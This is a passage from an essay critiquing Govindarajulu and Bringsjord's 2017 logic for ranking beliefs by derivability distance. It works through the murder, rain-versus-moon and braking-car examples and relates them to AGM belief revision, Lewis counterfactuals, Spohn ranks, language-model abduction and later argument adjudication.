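The simplest choice for π is the number of statements that the agent adds or removes, as with the library and the café. Suppose Γ also contains the event calculus axioms, the effects of a sale, and a time t₁ between t₀ and t₃. To prove that Alice did it, the agent adds one statement:

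- Nothing ended Alice's ownership between t₀ and t₃.

To prove that Bob did it, it adds two:

- Alice sold the gun to Bob at t₁.
- Nothing ended Bob's ownership between t₁ and t₃.

The distances of 1 and 2 would make Alice the more reasonable suspect. But adding the single statement "Bob did it" also proves that Bob did it, so both distances are 1 and the suspects tie.

The same method works for any proposition. Let r be the smallest number of statements the agent must remove from Γ before it can consistently add φ. If φ is not already derivable, its distance is 1 + r. The agent must add at least one statement, because removing statements never makes anything new derivable, and adding φ itself is enough. When Γ neither proves nor refutes φ, r is 0. Every undecided proposition that is not self-contradictory therefore has a distance of 1, so counting statements cannot rank one above another.

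Govindarajulu and Bringsjord saw that adding φ itself was undesirable. In the murder case they assume that the agent may add only the statements in their two stories, and this assumption determines the result. A more principled version would fix in advance what kinds of statement the agent may add. If it may add only statements that an event happened or that nothing ended a given fluent, the distances are again 1 and 2.

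Even then, adding one missing fact can often make a query provable or disprovable. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to find missing facts, uses a prompt that requests one such fact and accepts either kind.

### From some presumption to beyond reasonable doubt

Now suppose the agent becomes certain that Alice's ownership did not change between t₀ and t₃. It can then derive that Alice did it, so the distance is 0. The agent would have to drop its new belief and add the two statements about the sale to prove that Bob did it, so that distance is 3.

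For level 3, "beyond reasonable doubt", believing that Alice did it must be more reasonable than withholding judgment. The agent can derive that it believes Alice did it. To prove that it withholds judgment, it would have to remove at least one statement and add at least one, so the distance is at least 2. Believing is therefore more reasonable than withholding, and the agent reaches level 3.

The list of permitted additions affects this comparison too. If the agent may add only statements about the gun, it can never prove that it withholds judgment, with or without its new belief. Withholding would then be infinitely far away, and the agent would have reached level 3 before it learned anything. To get both of the paper's verdicts, we must also let the agent add "I withhold judgment on whether Alice did it" with a weight of 1. Withholding is then as reasonable as believing at first, and less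 reasonable once the agent learns that Alice kept the gun.

The weakest-premise rule gives a stronger result than level 3. The agent is now certain of every premise in the proof, so by that rule it should be certain that Alice did it.

### When the lack of a proof is evidence

A derivable proposition has a distance of 0, and an underivable one has a distance greater than 0 under any measure that gives every real change a positive score. The derivability criterion therefore ranks everything the agent can prove as more reasonable than everything it can't. Suppose the agent stored "Alice keeps a parrot" as a fact because a neighbour once mentioned it. The criterion ranks this above "Alice did not sell the gun in the last second before the murder", which the agent can't prove. Yet the second proposition seems more probable, because neighbours are sometimes wrong and hardly anyone sells a gun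 in any given second.

The lack of a proof is sometimes evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Robert Moore's example of a man who infers that he has no sister, because he would know if he had one. Its *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes a travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database and tells the customer there isn't one. The agent is relying on the closed-world assumption, that whatever a database does not imply is false. This is a good assumption about flights because airlines want people to find them.

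In the murder example, the strength of the evidence that Alice kept the gun depends on whether the agent would have heard about a sale. If the law requires a record of every gun sale and the agent has searched the records, finding no sale is strong evidence that she kept it, but it is weak evidence if people can sell guns privately. The distances are 1 and 2 in both situations, because neither δ nor π depends on how complete the agent's information is.

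A further problem would arise if an agent could inspect its own theory. Before it learned that Alice kept the gun, it would see that it had no proof about either suspect, and could derive that it believed neither. Withholding would then have a distance of 0 and be more reasonable than believing that Alice did it. Chisholm would have allowed this, since his proposition about the Pope also has some presumption in its favour without being acceptable. But in the 2017 system, having some presumption in its favour (level 2) is supposed to imply that a proposition is acceptable (level 1).

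### The same beliefs in different words

Counting statements also makes the ranking depend on how somebody wrote the theory. If the agent may add "Alice sold the gun to Bob at t₁, and nothing ended his ownership before t₃" as one statement, the suspects tie at one statement each.

The comparison also depends on how the agent represents time. Shanahan uses real numbers, so there is always a moment between the sale and the murder when Bob could lose the gun. If the agent instead counts in whole days and puts the sale on the day before the murder, no day lies between the two. It can then prove that Bob still had the gun without a second assumption, and the suspects tie again.

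An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) shows that rewording can even reverse a ranking. Two people believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. The first holds these as two separate beliefs. The second believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it exactly when the party supports it. Everything that follows from one pair of beliefs follows from the other. But the distances differ:

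| Proposition | Distance for the first person | Distance for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| The party won't support the subsidy, but Smith will vote for it | 2 | 3 |
| The party won't support the subsidy, and Smith won't vote for it | 3 | 2 |

The first person would have to give up only one belief to accept that Smith will defy her party, while the second would have to give up both. The encyclopedia treats this sensitivity as an advantage of working with lists of basic beliefs, because the two people hold the same beliefs in different ways. That seems right for Smith, since only the second person thinks of her as a loyal party member. But the same reasoning doesn't justify the sensitivity when a programmer happens to join two unrelated axioms with "and", so that removing both counts as one removal instead of two.

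### Short stories and likely stories

Alice's story can be less probable than Bob's even though it is shorter. Suppose that guns of this kind usually change hands, and that Alice had only a 0.3 chance of keeping hers until the murder. Whether Bob is more likely than Alice to be the murderer then depends on who would have bought the gun. If Alice had a 0.5 chance of selling it to Bob, and he then had a 0.8 chance of keeping it, he had a 0.4 chance of owning it at t₃. Given that one of the two owned it then, the probability that Bob is the murderer is 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57.

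If Bob was one of many possible buyers, with only a 0.05 chance of getting the gun from Alice, his chance of owning it at t₃ falls to 0.04. The probability that Alice is the murderer is then 0.3 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.88, even though she probably would have sold the gun. The distances are 1 and 2 in both cases, and would be the same whether Alice owned the gun the day before the murder or thirty years before it.

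Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In weighted abduction, each assumption has its own cost, and the agent prefers the explanation with the lowest total. A natural cost is −ln p, where p is the probability of the assumption given those already made, because adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. When Bob is the likely buyer, Alice's single assumption costs 1.20 and Bob's two cost 0.92 together, so the agent prefers Bob's explanation even though it is longer. When Bob is one of many buyers, his explanation costs 3.22.

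Weights like these solve the problem only by supplying probabilities, and the reason for using distance was that the agent had none. An agent that roughly knows how often guns change hands would probably do better to turn that knowledge into a rough probability than to count statements.

### Finding the smallest change

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list the search for the smallest change among their harder open problems. If a theory in first-order logic proves φ, a program can eventually confirm that it does. But no program can confirm the consistency of every consistent theory, so an agent may find a promising change and never learn whether the definition permits it.

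Propositional logic avoids this obstacle, because a program can test any finite theory for consistency, but finding explanations is still hard. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1995 that deciding whether an explanation exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Even an agent that could instantly test any theory for consistency would probably face an exponential search through possible additions. The murder case is easy only because somebody has already narrowed the search to two stories.

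### Defaults and belief revision

An agent could adopt persistence as a rule with exceptions instead of measuring the distance to each suspect. In Raymond Reiter's default logic, such a rule might let the agent conclude that Alice still owns the gun if she once owned it and nothing the agent accepts contradicts her still owning it. The agent then concludes that Alice did it, and withdraws that conclusion if it learns that she sold the gun.

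Defaults can conflict. Suppose Alice is a gun dealer, and another default is that dealers sell their stock within a year. If the murder happened two years after t₀, one default supports the conclusion that she still had the gun, and the other that she didn't. A sceptical reasoner accepts neither conclusion. Many systems instead apply the more specific default, here the one about dealers, because dealers are a kind of owner. Either response seems better than blaming Alice because the story that makes her guilty is shorter.

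The event calculus can also suspend persistence for particular facts. In another of Shanahan's examples, somebody loads a gun, spins the chamber as in Russian roulette, and shoots. The spin "releases" the fact that the gun is loaded, so the agent can no longer derive whether the victim is alive. A programmer could let "Alice put the gun up for auction" release her ownership in the same way.

The derivability criterion most closely resembles belief revision theory. The dominant model of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In AGM, an agent accepts φ by giving up enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply ¬φ, then adding φ, much as it removes Λ and adds Θ under the derivability criterion.

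AGM offers a finer criterion for what to remove. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, roughly how useful they are in inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched first. Laws of nature are usually more entrenched than single facts. Suppose the agent believes that Alice kept the gun and then has to accept that Bob did it. It could give up the belief about Alice, or it could give up the first axiom of the event calculus and with it much of what it knows about anything that lasts. Each option removes one statement, so an agent that only counts statements can't choose between them, but an agent guided by entrenchment gives up the belief about Alice.

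AGM also avoids the problem of wording, because it works with everything that follows from the agent's beliefs instead of a particular list of them. Adam Grove's 1988 version arranges possible worlds in nested spheres around those that fit the agent's beliefs. We could define a proposition's distance by the smallest sphere that contains a world where it is true. Rewording the axioms would not change this distance, but we would still have to specify the spheres.

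However, if the agent has no view about what happened to the gun, the innermost sphere contains worlds where Alice did it and worlds where Bob did it. The suspects tie, just as they do when the agent may add any statement. Entrenchment doesn't help, because every proposition the agent doesn't believe has the same lowest rank. To separate the suspects, the agent has to start with a weakly entrenched belief that Alice kept the gun. "Alice did it" is then true in every world in the innermost sphere, and "Bob did it" is true only in worlds further out.

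This seems the best way to rescue the 2017 verdict, since it makes the persistence assumption explicit and lets the agent give it up. It works less well for a detective who receives one clue after another. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief change, notes that the original postulates don't constrain how a later revision should depend on earlier ones.

### Letting a language model supply the missing facts

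Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the two stories about the gun themselves, but a language model could also generate such assumptions. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) divide abduction into two stages, generating hypotheses and selecting the best one. In the murder case, the first stage produces the two stories and the second chooses between them. Salimi and colleagues warn that a model's higher accuracy on abductive tasks doesn't necessarily mean that it is reasoning about explanations.

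Several recent systems combine a model with a logic solver. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) explains that solvers often fail because nobody has stated an obvious fact. Its system, ARGOS, has a language model supply such facts until the solver can answer.

Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* that people's common sense differs, so no single set of assumptions will suit everyone. Their program, PACS, aims to estimate which answer most people would reach. A model adds assumptions one at a time until it reaches an answer, while a solver measures how far each addition narrows the problem. PACS collects many such chains of assumptions and takes a majority vote of their answers. Applied to the murder, it would generate many plausible histories of the gun and count how many end with Alice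 as its owner.

Cotnareanu and colleagues tested PACS on logic puzzles with a missing link, which annotators had created by, for example, changing "professor" to "teacher" in part of the text. With Llama 3.3 70B, PACS answered 88% correctly and ARGOS 80%. A majority vote over 20 ordinary chains of reasoning, without a solver, scored 77%. LLM-Tres, which relies on the single most probable proof it finds, scored 63%, but it also searches a much narrower range of assumptions, so the gap can't be attributed to voting alone. On CosmosQA, a test of everyday reading comprehension, PACS scored 91%, only one percentage point above the 20-chain vote.

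Small changes still have a use in PACS. The program favours assumptions that bring the solver closer to an answer, and with a smaller Llama model its chains on the logic puzzles averaged 4.6 steps, compared with 6.7 for a rival search method. But it uses brevity only to guide the search and decides the answer by vote. That is a better use of brevity, although the vote relies on common sense, which can be wrong. If most people underestimate how often guns like Alice's change hands, even a perfect estimate of their opinion will point to Alice.

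## Rain last week and a moon of cheese: comparing propositions known to be false

An agent can also compare two propositions that it knows are false, unlike in the murder mystery, where either suspect might have been guilty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of "It rained last week", said after a dry week, and "The moon is made of cheese". The first seems easier to accept, and their system is meant to rank it as more reasonable because accepting it requires a smaller change to the agent's beliefs.

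They call such propositions counterfactuals. Philosophers usually reserve that word for conditionals such as "Had I not braked, we would have collided", so we will say "counterfactual propositions" instead.

### Why the car braked

Suppose a self-driving car brakes sharply and a passenger asks why. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that an agent can explain an action by saying that the belief behind it was more reasonable than its negation, and then naming the criterion it used to compare them. The car could answer that it was more reasonable to believe that a lorry had stopped ahead than that none had. A fuller answer would add, "Had I not braked, we would have collided."

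An agent can test this conditional by ranking two counterfactual propositions. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) says that "if A had been true, C would have been true" holds when some possible world where A and C are both true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. (A possible world is a complete way things could have been.) If we replace similarity with distance from the agent's theory, the car has to compare "I did not brake and we collided" with "I did not brake and we did not collide".

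Suppose its background theory contains five statements:

- The car braked.
- A lorry had stopped in the car's lane.
- The car did not swerve.
- If a lorry has stopped in a car's lane and the car neither brakes nor swerves, the car collides.
- If a car brakes, it does not collide.

Let distance again be the number of statements added or removed. To prove that the car did not brake and collided, the agent replaces the first statement with its negation, which takes two changes. The collision then follows from the remaining statements. To prove that the car did not brake and did not collide, the agent must also remove the statement about the lorry, the statement that the car did not swerve, or the rule about collisions, so it needs three changes. The first proposition is closer, and the car's explanation is correct.

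The agent can tell a passenger that, without braking, the car would have missed the lorry only if it had swerved or the lorry had not been there. "Two changes instead of three" would mean little to the passenger.

Later the same year, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, defined such conditionals without using any ranking. They wanted to use these conditionals in ethics as well as explanation. Under one version of the doctrine of double effect, an agent that does something with both good and bad effects must believe that it would have acted differently if it had had a harmless alternative.

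Under the paper's definition, an agent can prove "if φ were true, ψ would be true" when some part of its theory is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ. In the paper's simplest example, the theory contains "All humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human". The agent can keep the first statement and prove "If Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human", or keep the second and prove "If Socrates were not mortal, he would be human". The paper also states that an agent can combine two conditionals with the same "if" part. Combining these two would make Socrates both human and not human, which the definition rules out.

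The linguist Angelika Kratzer's approach is stricter. Lewis (1981) explains in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals* that ψ must follow however the agent cuts down its theory, as long as it removes no more than it has to. Under this rule, neither conditional about Socrates is true. For only the natural one to be true, the agent has to treat the law about all humans as more entrenched than the fact about one man. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left connecting their conditionals with their uncertainty system to future work.

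### The distance to a moon of cheese

Now suppose that the agent knows seven things about last week's weather, the moon and cheese:

- It did not rain last week.
- The moon is made of rock.
- The moon is billions of years old.
- The moon is more than three times as dense as water.
- Nothing made of cheese is made of rock.
- Nothing made of cheese is billions of years old.
- Nothing made of cheese is more than three times as dense as water.

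To prove that it rained, the agent removes the first statement and adds its negation, so the distance is 2. To prove that the moon is made of cheese, the agent must remove three conflicting statements, about rock, age and density, and add the claim about cheese, so the distance is 4. Rain is the more reasonable proposition because its distance is smaller.

This result depends on how much the agent has recorded about each subject. If the theory replaces the statement about rain with readings of zero from five rain gauges, and adds for each gauge that it would have registered any rain, then rain conflicts with the theory in five ways and has a distance of 6. The moon of cheese then becomes more reasonable than rain. The extra readings are good evidence that the week was dry, but they hardly make rain more far-fetched than a moon of cheese.

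### The tie at probability zero

Taken literally, the 2017 definition never compares these distances. As Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out, an agent that is certain both propositions are false gives each a probability of 0. Both probabilities exist, so the probability criterion applies, and because they are equal, neither proposition is more reasonable than the other. The third clause, the derivability criterion, compares distances only when a probability is missing, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use it here anyway.

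They could reply that they are comparing the agent's beliefs in the two propositions, and that their probability function doesn't cover propositions about beliefs. But their solution to the lottery paradox compares two beliefs by the probabilities of the propositions believed. If the agent may compare beliefs this way, its beliefs in rain last week and in a moon of cheese tie, because both propositions have probability 0, and if it may not, the solution to the paradox fails.

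An agent could avoid assigning probabilities of zero by never being completely certain. It might give rain last week a probability of 0.01, in case the gauge was broken, and a moon of cheese far less. These numbers measure how likely the agent is to be mistaken, not how easily things could have gone otherwise. Somebody who has just watched a coin land tails has almost no doubt that it did, yet it could easily have landed heads.

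Another option is to treat a probability of 0 as missing. The agent would then use distance even to compare a known falsehood with something that might be true. Suppose each statement it adds can cover only one coin toss. "The next ten tosses will all land heads" has a probability of 1/1,024 and needs ten added statements. "It rained last week", which the agent knows is false, needs only two changes, so the agent would find it more reasonable than a proposition that could come true.

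Keeping the probability criterion and using distance only to break ties between propositions with a probability of 0 works better. Anything with a positive probability then ranks above all of them. Ties at other probabilities should stand. For example, "The next toss will land heads" and "The next two tosses will match" both have a probability of one half, and the second needs an extra statement only because it is about two tosses.

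### Probabilities for impossible suppositions

A more ambitious fix would let the agent ask how probable it is that it rained, given that either it rained or the moon is made of cheese. The probability of φ given ψ is ordinarily the probability of both divided by the probability of ψ, but here ψ has probability 0, so the ratio is undefined.

Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, compares three ways to handle conditioning on a proposition with probability 0. Popper functions take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division, so the probability of φ given ψ can exist even when ψ has probability 0. A lexicographic system is a list of probability functions, and the agent turns to a later function when it has to discard the hypothesis behind an earlier one. A nonstandard probability function can use infinitesimals,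 which are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number.

Suppose the agent's first function is certain of a dry week and a moon of rock, its second of a rainy week and a moon of rock, and its third of a dry week and a moon of cheese. All three approaches then rank rain first:

| Approach | Rain last week | Moon of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Popper function, given that at least one is true | 1 | 0 |
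| Lexicographic list | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Infinitesimal ε | about ε | about ε² |

The agent compares two lists at the first place where they differ, which here is the second.

Halpern proves that lexicographic and infinitesimal probabilities are equivalent when there are finitely many possibilities, in the sense that they can represent the same preferences between bets. With infinitely many, infinitesimals are more general. Popper functions are less expressive even when there are only two outcomes. Suppose the first function in a lexicographic list gives each outcome a probability of one half, and the second is certain of outcome 1. An agent with this list slightly prefers a bet on outcome 1 to an equal bet on outcome 2, but any increase in the payoff on outcome 2 reverses the preference, a pattern that no Popper function can represent.

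The choice between the three approaches hardly matters for comparing rain last week with a moon of cheese, because the agent needs to know which hypothesis to fall back on first, and none of them determines that from its axioms. Using distance to break ties at probability 0 does determine it, so this is the more practical repair if the agent has a sensible measure of distance.

### Nearest worlds and ranks

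Lewis ordered propositions by closeness in *Counterfactuals* (1973). One proposition is more possible than another when the nearest world where it is true is closer to the actual world than the nearest world where the other is true. *PUC-Logic* (2014) notes that Lewis showed how to define counterfactual conditionals from this relation.

In comparative possibility, as Halpern explains in *Defining Relative Likelihood in Partially-Ordered Preferential Structures*, if φ ranks above ψ and above χ, it also ranks above "ψ or χ". If rain last week ranks above a moon of cheese, a moon of chalk and a moon of jam, it also ranks above "The moon is made of cheese, chalk or jam". The same holds for a longer list of materials, as long as rain ranks above each one. Probability works differently, because enough small probabilities can add up to more than a large one. Halpern therefore suggests reading the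 relation as "much more likely than".

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions put numbers on a similar ordering. Each world gets a rank, which is 0 if the agent doesn't disbelieve it and higher the more firmly it does. For example:

| | Moon of rock | Moon of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Dry week | 0 | 8 |
| Rainy week | 1 | 9 |

A proposition's rank is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true, so rain has rank 1 and a moon of cheese has rank 8. The agent believes a proposition when its negation has a rank above 0. The rank of φ given ψ is the rank of "φ and ψ" minus the rank of ψ. Rain and a moon of cheese together have rank 9, so rain has rank 9 − 8 = 1 given a moon of cheese, and the agent would still believe that the week was dry.

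The numbers also let the agent revise its beliefs repeatedly, a problem that the original AGM postulates left open. Suppose it learns, with a firmness of 2, that it did rain. It lowers both rainy worlds by 1, so that the nearer one has rank 0, and raises both dry worlds by 2. The dry worlds now have ranks 2 and 10 and the rainy ones 0 and 8, and the agent can revise these ranks again in the same way. Ranks behave much like powers of an infinitesimal ε, so before this revision rain corresponded to ε and a moon of cheese to ε⁸.

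### When the nearest theory and the nearest world disagree

Counting changed axioms is close to a ranking function. Let the rank of a world be the number of the agent's axioms that are false in it. To accept a proposition that contradicts its theory, the agent has to remove the axioms that are false in the nearest world where the proposition is true, then add one statement. The distance is that world's rank plus one. The nearest world where the moon is made of cheese has rank 3, so the distance is 4. If the agent may add any statement, measuring by nearest theory or by nearest world puts all counterfactual propositions in the same order.

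The distance measure and comparative possibility can disagree when the theory leaves something open. Suppose the theory contains "p or q" but neither p nor q, as when the detective knows only that Alice or Bob is the murderer. "Alice or Bob did it" is derivable, so its distance is 0, while "Alice did it" and "Bob did it" each have a distance of 1. No ordering of worlds can reproduce this ranking. The nearest world where "Alice or Bob did it" is true is also the nearest world where Alice did it or the nearest where Bob did it, so by comparative possibility the disjunction must tie with at least one of its disjuncts.

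Distance seems right here, because the agent is certain that one of the two did it but isn't certain which. Spohn's functions can also capture the difference, since they rank each proposition's negation. "Neither of them did it" has a rank above 0, but "Alice didn't do it" may have a rank of 0. Lewis proved that orderings of worlds and sets of premises give counterfactual conditionals the same truth values, but he assumed that the premises together single out the actual world, which a detective's theory doesn't do.

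If we restrict what the agent may add, the disagreement extends to counterfactual propositions. Suppose the agent knows that it didn't rain last week and that any rain would have fallen on Monday or Tuesday. It may add "It rained last week" and, as a separate statement, that a particular day was dry. "It rained on Monday or Tuesday" then has a distance of 2. "It rained on Monday" has a distance of 3, because the agent also has to add that Tuesday was dry. The same applies to "It rained on Tuesday", with the days swapped.

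### If Nixon had pressed the button

The philosopher Kit Fine objected that Lewis's analysis gives the wrong result for "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust". Suppose the conditional is true and no holocaust ever happens. A world where Nixon presses the button and the signal fails in the wire seems far more like ours than a world where a holocaust follows, so the conditional would be false on Lewis's analysis.

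Lewis replied that offhand impressions of similarity are the wrong guide. Bennett, in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, remarks that Lewis's earlier appeal to a "familiar notion" of similarity suggested that he relied on such impressions, but calls this a misunderstanding. Lewis instead starts from conditionals that we know are true and looks for a kind of similarity that fits them. He assumes deterministic laws, so something has to break a law if Nixon is to press the button after exactly the same past. He considers four worlds where Nixon presses it:

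| World | Before the button | Afterwards | Breaches of our laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holocaust | Same as ours until just before | Rockets launch | One small |
| No breach | Different throughout the past | Different | None |
| Signal fails | Same as ours until just before | No holocaust, but fingerprints and memories remain | Two small |
| Perfect cover-up | Same as ours until just before | Soon exactly like ours again | One small, one large |

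For the holocaust world to be the closest, Lewis needs four priorities, in this order:

1. Avoid large, widespread breaches of law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time that matches ours perfectly.
3. Avoid even small breaches of law.
4. Give approximate similarity little or no weight.

The first priority eliminates the perfect cover-up, and the second eliminates the world with no breach. The holocaust world then ranks above the world where the signal fails, because it has one small breach instead of two. Civilisation survives in the world where the signal fails, but this counts for almost nothing because that world matches ours only approximately.

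A count of changed axioms is open to Fine's objection too. The car's theory contained no record of what happened after it braked. Now add three statements:

- The car did not collide.
- The car's bumper is undamaged.
- If a car collides, its bumper is damaged.

To prove "I did not brake and we collided", the agent must now also give up the statement that it didn't collide and one of the two statements about bumpers, which raises the distance from 2 to 4. The distance to "I did not brake and we did not collide" is still 3, so the agent concludes that, had it not braked, there would have been no collision. More evidence that the car is intact makes the result worse.

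These distances apply to a different question. If the car learned that its log was wrong and it had never braked, it should still believe that it hadn't collided, because its bumper is undamaged. An agent therefore needs one distance for correcting its beliefs and another for supposing that things had gone differently. Popper functions and ranking functions don't remove this need, because an agent that applies them to everything it now knows will also keep believing that the bumper is undamaged.

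For the second purpose, the agent can discard its records of what happened after the moment of braking and use its rules to derive what follows. The distances are then 2 and 3 again. This is easy in the event calculus, which attaches times to facts. Lewis considers a similar analysis, which keeps the past, changes the present and lets the laws determine the future. He thinks it works in many ordinary cases but isn't general enough, because suppositions such as "if kangaroos had no tails" are not about a particular time. The supposition that the moon is made of cheese has the same problem, because there is no obvious moment at which to make the change.

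The agent also has to distinguish a local exception from the loss of a whole law. When Lewis stops the signal in the wire, he breaks a law once. If an agent deletes its rule about collisions, it gives up the rule for every car and lorry, even though this is only one change in a simple count.

In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek argues that accounts based on the "most similar" worlds have structural problems with both "most" and "similar". A better measure of similarity would at most solve the problems with "similar".

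### Measuring similarity by analogy

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose one such measure, based on analogy. If a new statement is similar in structure to statements the agent already accepts, the agent may be more justified in accepting it. They mention a measure they developed with John Licato and others in 2013, but they don't apply it to rain or the moon.

An agent could not separate the two propositions by structure alone. "The moon is made of cheese" differs by one word from "The moon is made of rock", just as "It rained last week" differs by one word from "It rained last month". The agent would also need to know that one week's weather is often like another's, whereas rock and cheese have little in common. It has to know which similarities matter. Lewis points out, for example, that the ratio of vowels to consonants has no bearing on how similar Wittgenstein's philosophy is to Heidegger's.

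The measure would also have to cover what the agent gives up. An analogy with earlier wet weeks may show that rain is an ordinary addition to the theory, but it doesn't determine how reluctant the agent should be to remove a gauge reading. For that, the agent needs something like entrenchment, which would make a law about all cheese harder to give up than a single reading.

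## Drones, a driverless car and the Monty Hall problem: how later systems rank beliefs

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord presented their 2017 system as a work in progress. They later worked with Michael Giancola and other colleagues to build several more systems that give beliefs numbered levels and settle disagreements in favour of the higher level. They applied these systems to a fatal car accident, a plan to blow up a building and the Monty Hall problem. In the 2017 system, an agent had to compare beliefs before it could give any of them a level. In most of the later systems, a programmer or the rule that produced a belief sets its level first, and the agent then compares two numbers.

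The scale changed too. *Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI* (Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2020) uses 13 values, from −6 to 6. Positive values are degrees of belief, negative values are degrees of disbelief, and 0 ("counterbalanced") means the agent leans neither way. *Novel Intensional Defeasible Reasoning for AI* (Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2022) names the values. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord and colleagues, 2023) uses 11 values, from −5 to 5.

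| Level | 2017 scale | 13-value scale | 11-value scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | Certain | – |
| 5 | Certain | Evident | Certain |
| 4 | Evident | Overwhelmingly likely | Evident |
| 3 | Beyond reasonable doubt | Very likely | Overwhelmingly likely, or beyond reasonable doubt |
| 2 | Some presumption in favour | Likely | Likely |
| 1 | Acceptable | More likely than not | More likely than not |

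The 2023 paper states as a theorem that if a proposition has the value 5, its negation has the value 0. An agent certain that 2 + 2 = 4 would then be undecided about whether 2 + 2 is something else. The negation's value should presumably be −5, since the 2022 paper treats negative values as the negations of positive ones.

### Whether the car needed to brake

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber travelling at 44 mph killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a four-lane road. It was the first time that an autonomous car had killed a pedestrian. Giancola and colleagues describe the last few seconds, drawing on a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board:

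| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian |
| About 5.2 | The lidar, a laser sensor, detects her and classifies her as "Other" and not moving |
| Next 2.5 seconds | The classification alternates between "Vehicle" and "Other" |
| 2.6 | The lidar classifies her as a bicycle, and the car again concludes that she is not moving |
| 1.5 | The classification changes to "Unknown"; she is now in the car's lane, and the car plans to steer right |
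| 1.2 | The lidar classifies her as a bicycle again, and the car finds that it can no longer steer around her |
| 0.2 | The car begins to brake |

Each time the car reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her previous positions, so it could not predict her path.

Giancola and colleagues propose giving a car several automated reasoners and an adjudicator that chooses between their arguments. In their example, one reasoner follows the Uber's software and the other keeps the pedestrian's earlier positions however the car classifies her. When the radar first detects her, both believe at level 1 that she is stationary and that the car will not hit her. Once the lidar detects her, they disagree:

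- The first reasoner believes at level 1 that she is stationary. It concludes, also at level 1, that the car will not hit her and does not need to brake.
- The second reasoner believes at level 2 that she is moving and that she has not noticed the car. It concludes, also at level 2, that the car is going to hit her and needs to brake.

The adjudicator chooses the argument with the higher level, so the car brakes.

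The paper gives only a sketch of each argument. No program could yet generate the full versions, so Giancola and colleagues ran simplified ones in their theorem prover, ShadowProver. It took 0.35 seconds for the first argument and 0.32 seconds for the second. They conclude that the car could have started braking 0.35 seconds after the lidar detected the pedestrian, about 4.85 seconds before the collision. At 44 mph, the car would have had about 95 metres to stop, far more than a car normally needs.

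None of the three criteria from 2017 determines the result. The reasoners have no probabilities, and nobody measures the distance to either conclusion. Computing time, one of the ways suggested in 2017 to measure a proof, would also have favoured braking, but a difference of three hundredths of a second is not a good reason to brake. Giancola and colleagues chose the levels themselves, explaining in a footnote that the second reasoner's belief deserves a higher level because it relies on several observations, while each of the first reasoner's beliefs relies on only one.

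More observations are better evidence if their errors are independent. But the Uber repeatedly lost track of the pedestrian's movement for the same reason, so an adjudicator that counted each "not moving" as a new observation would become more confident in the same mistake. The adjudicator also contributes little in this example, since the second reasoner would have braked without it, and the important change is that the car keeps a record of where the pedestrian was.

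Comparing levels also ignores how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, and that braking would prevent the collision. The car should then brake whenever the probability of a collision is above about 1 in 1,000. But if the argument for braking were at level 1 and the argument against it at level 2, the adjudicator would let the car drive on.

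The 2022 paper applies the 13-value scale to the Nixon diamond, a standard example of conflicting generalisations. Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. By the weakest-premise rule, each conclusion gets the level of its weaker premise:

| Generalisation | Fact about Nixon | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Quakers are pacifists (4) | Nixon was a Quaker (1) | Nixon was a pacifist (1) |
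| Republicans are not pacifists (3) | Nixon was a Republican (5) | Nixon was not a pacifist (3) |

The agent should therefore believe that Nixon was not a pacifist. The authors again assigned the levels by their own judgment. Nixon formally registered as a Republican, but they think having Quaker parents makes it at most "likely" that he was a Quaker. Raising the premise that he was a Quaker to level 2 would not change the result.

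The two-level limit in the 2017 system would have blocked the argument that Nixon was a pacifist, because its premises are three levels apart. The newer rule requires only that the premises do not contradict one another, so it allows this argument as well as ordinary inferences such as the one about the library's Tuesday hours. It does not solve the lottery problem, though, because the beliefs that each of the first 600 billion tickets will lose are consistent with one another, so the agent can still combine them.

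### Counting drones

One of the later systems does keep the relation "more reasonable than", but defines it by how many agents hold a belief. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, imagine a NATO squad with intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack. The squad must decide whether to destroy the building, which may contain civilians. Under the doctrine of double effect, one condition is that destroying it would do enough good on balance. An adjudicating agent assesses this from four reports:

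1. At t₁, it has a report from a high-altitude drone that has detected nobody and believes that the building is empty. On this view, destroying it would not do enough good.
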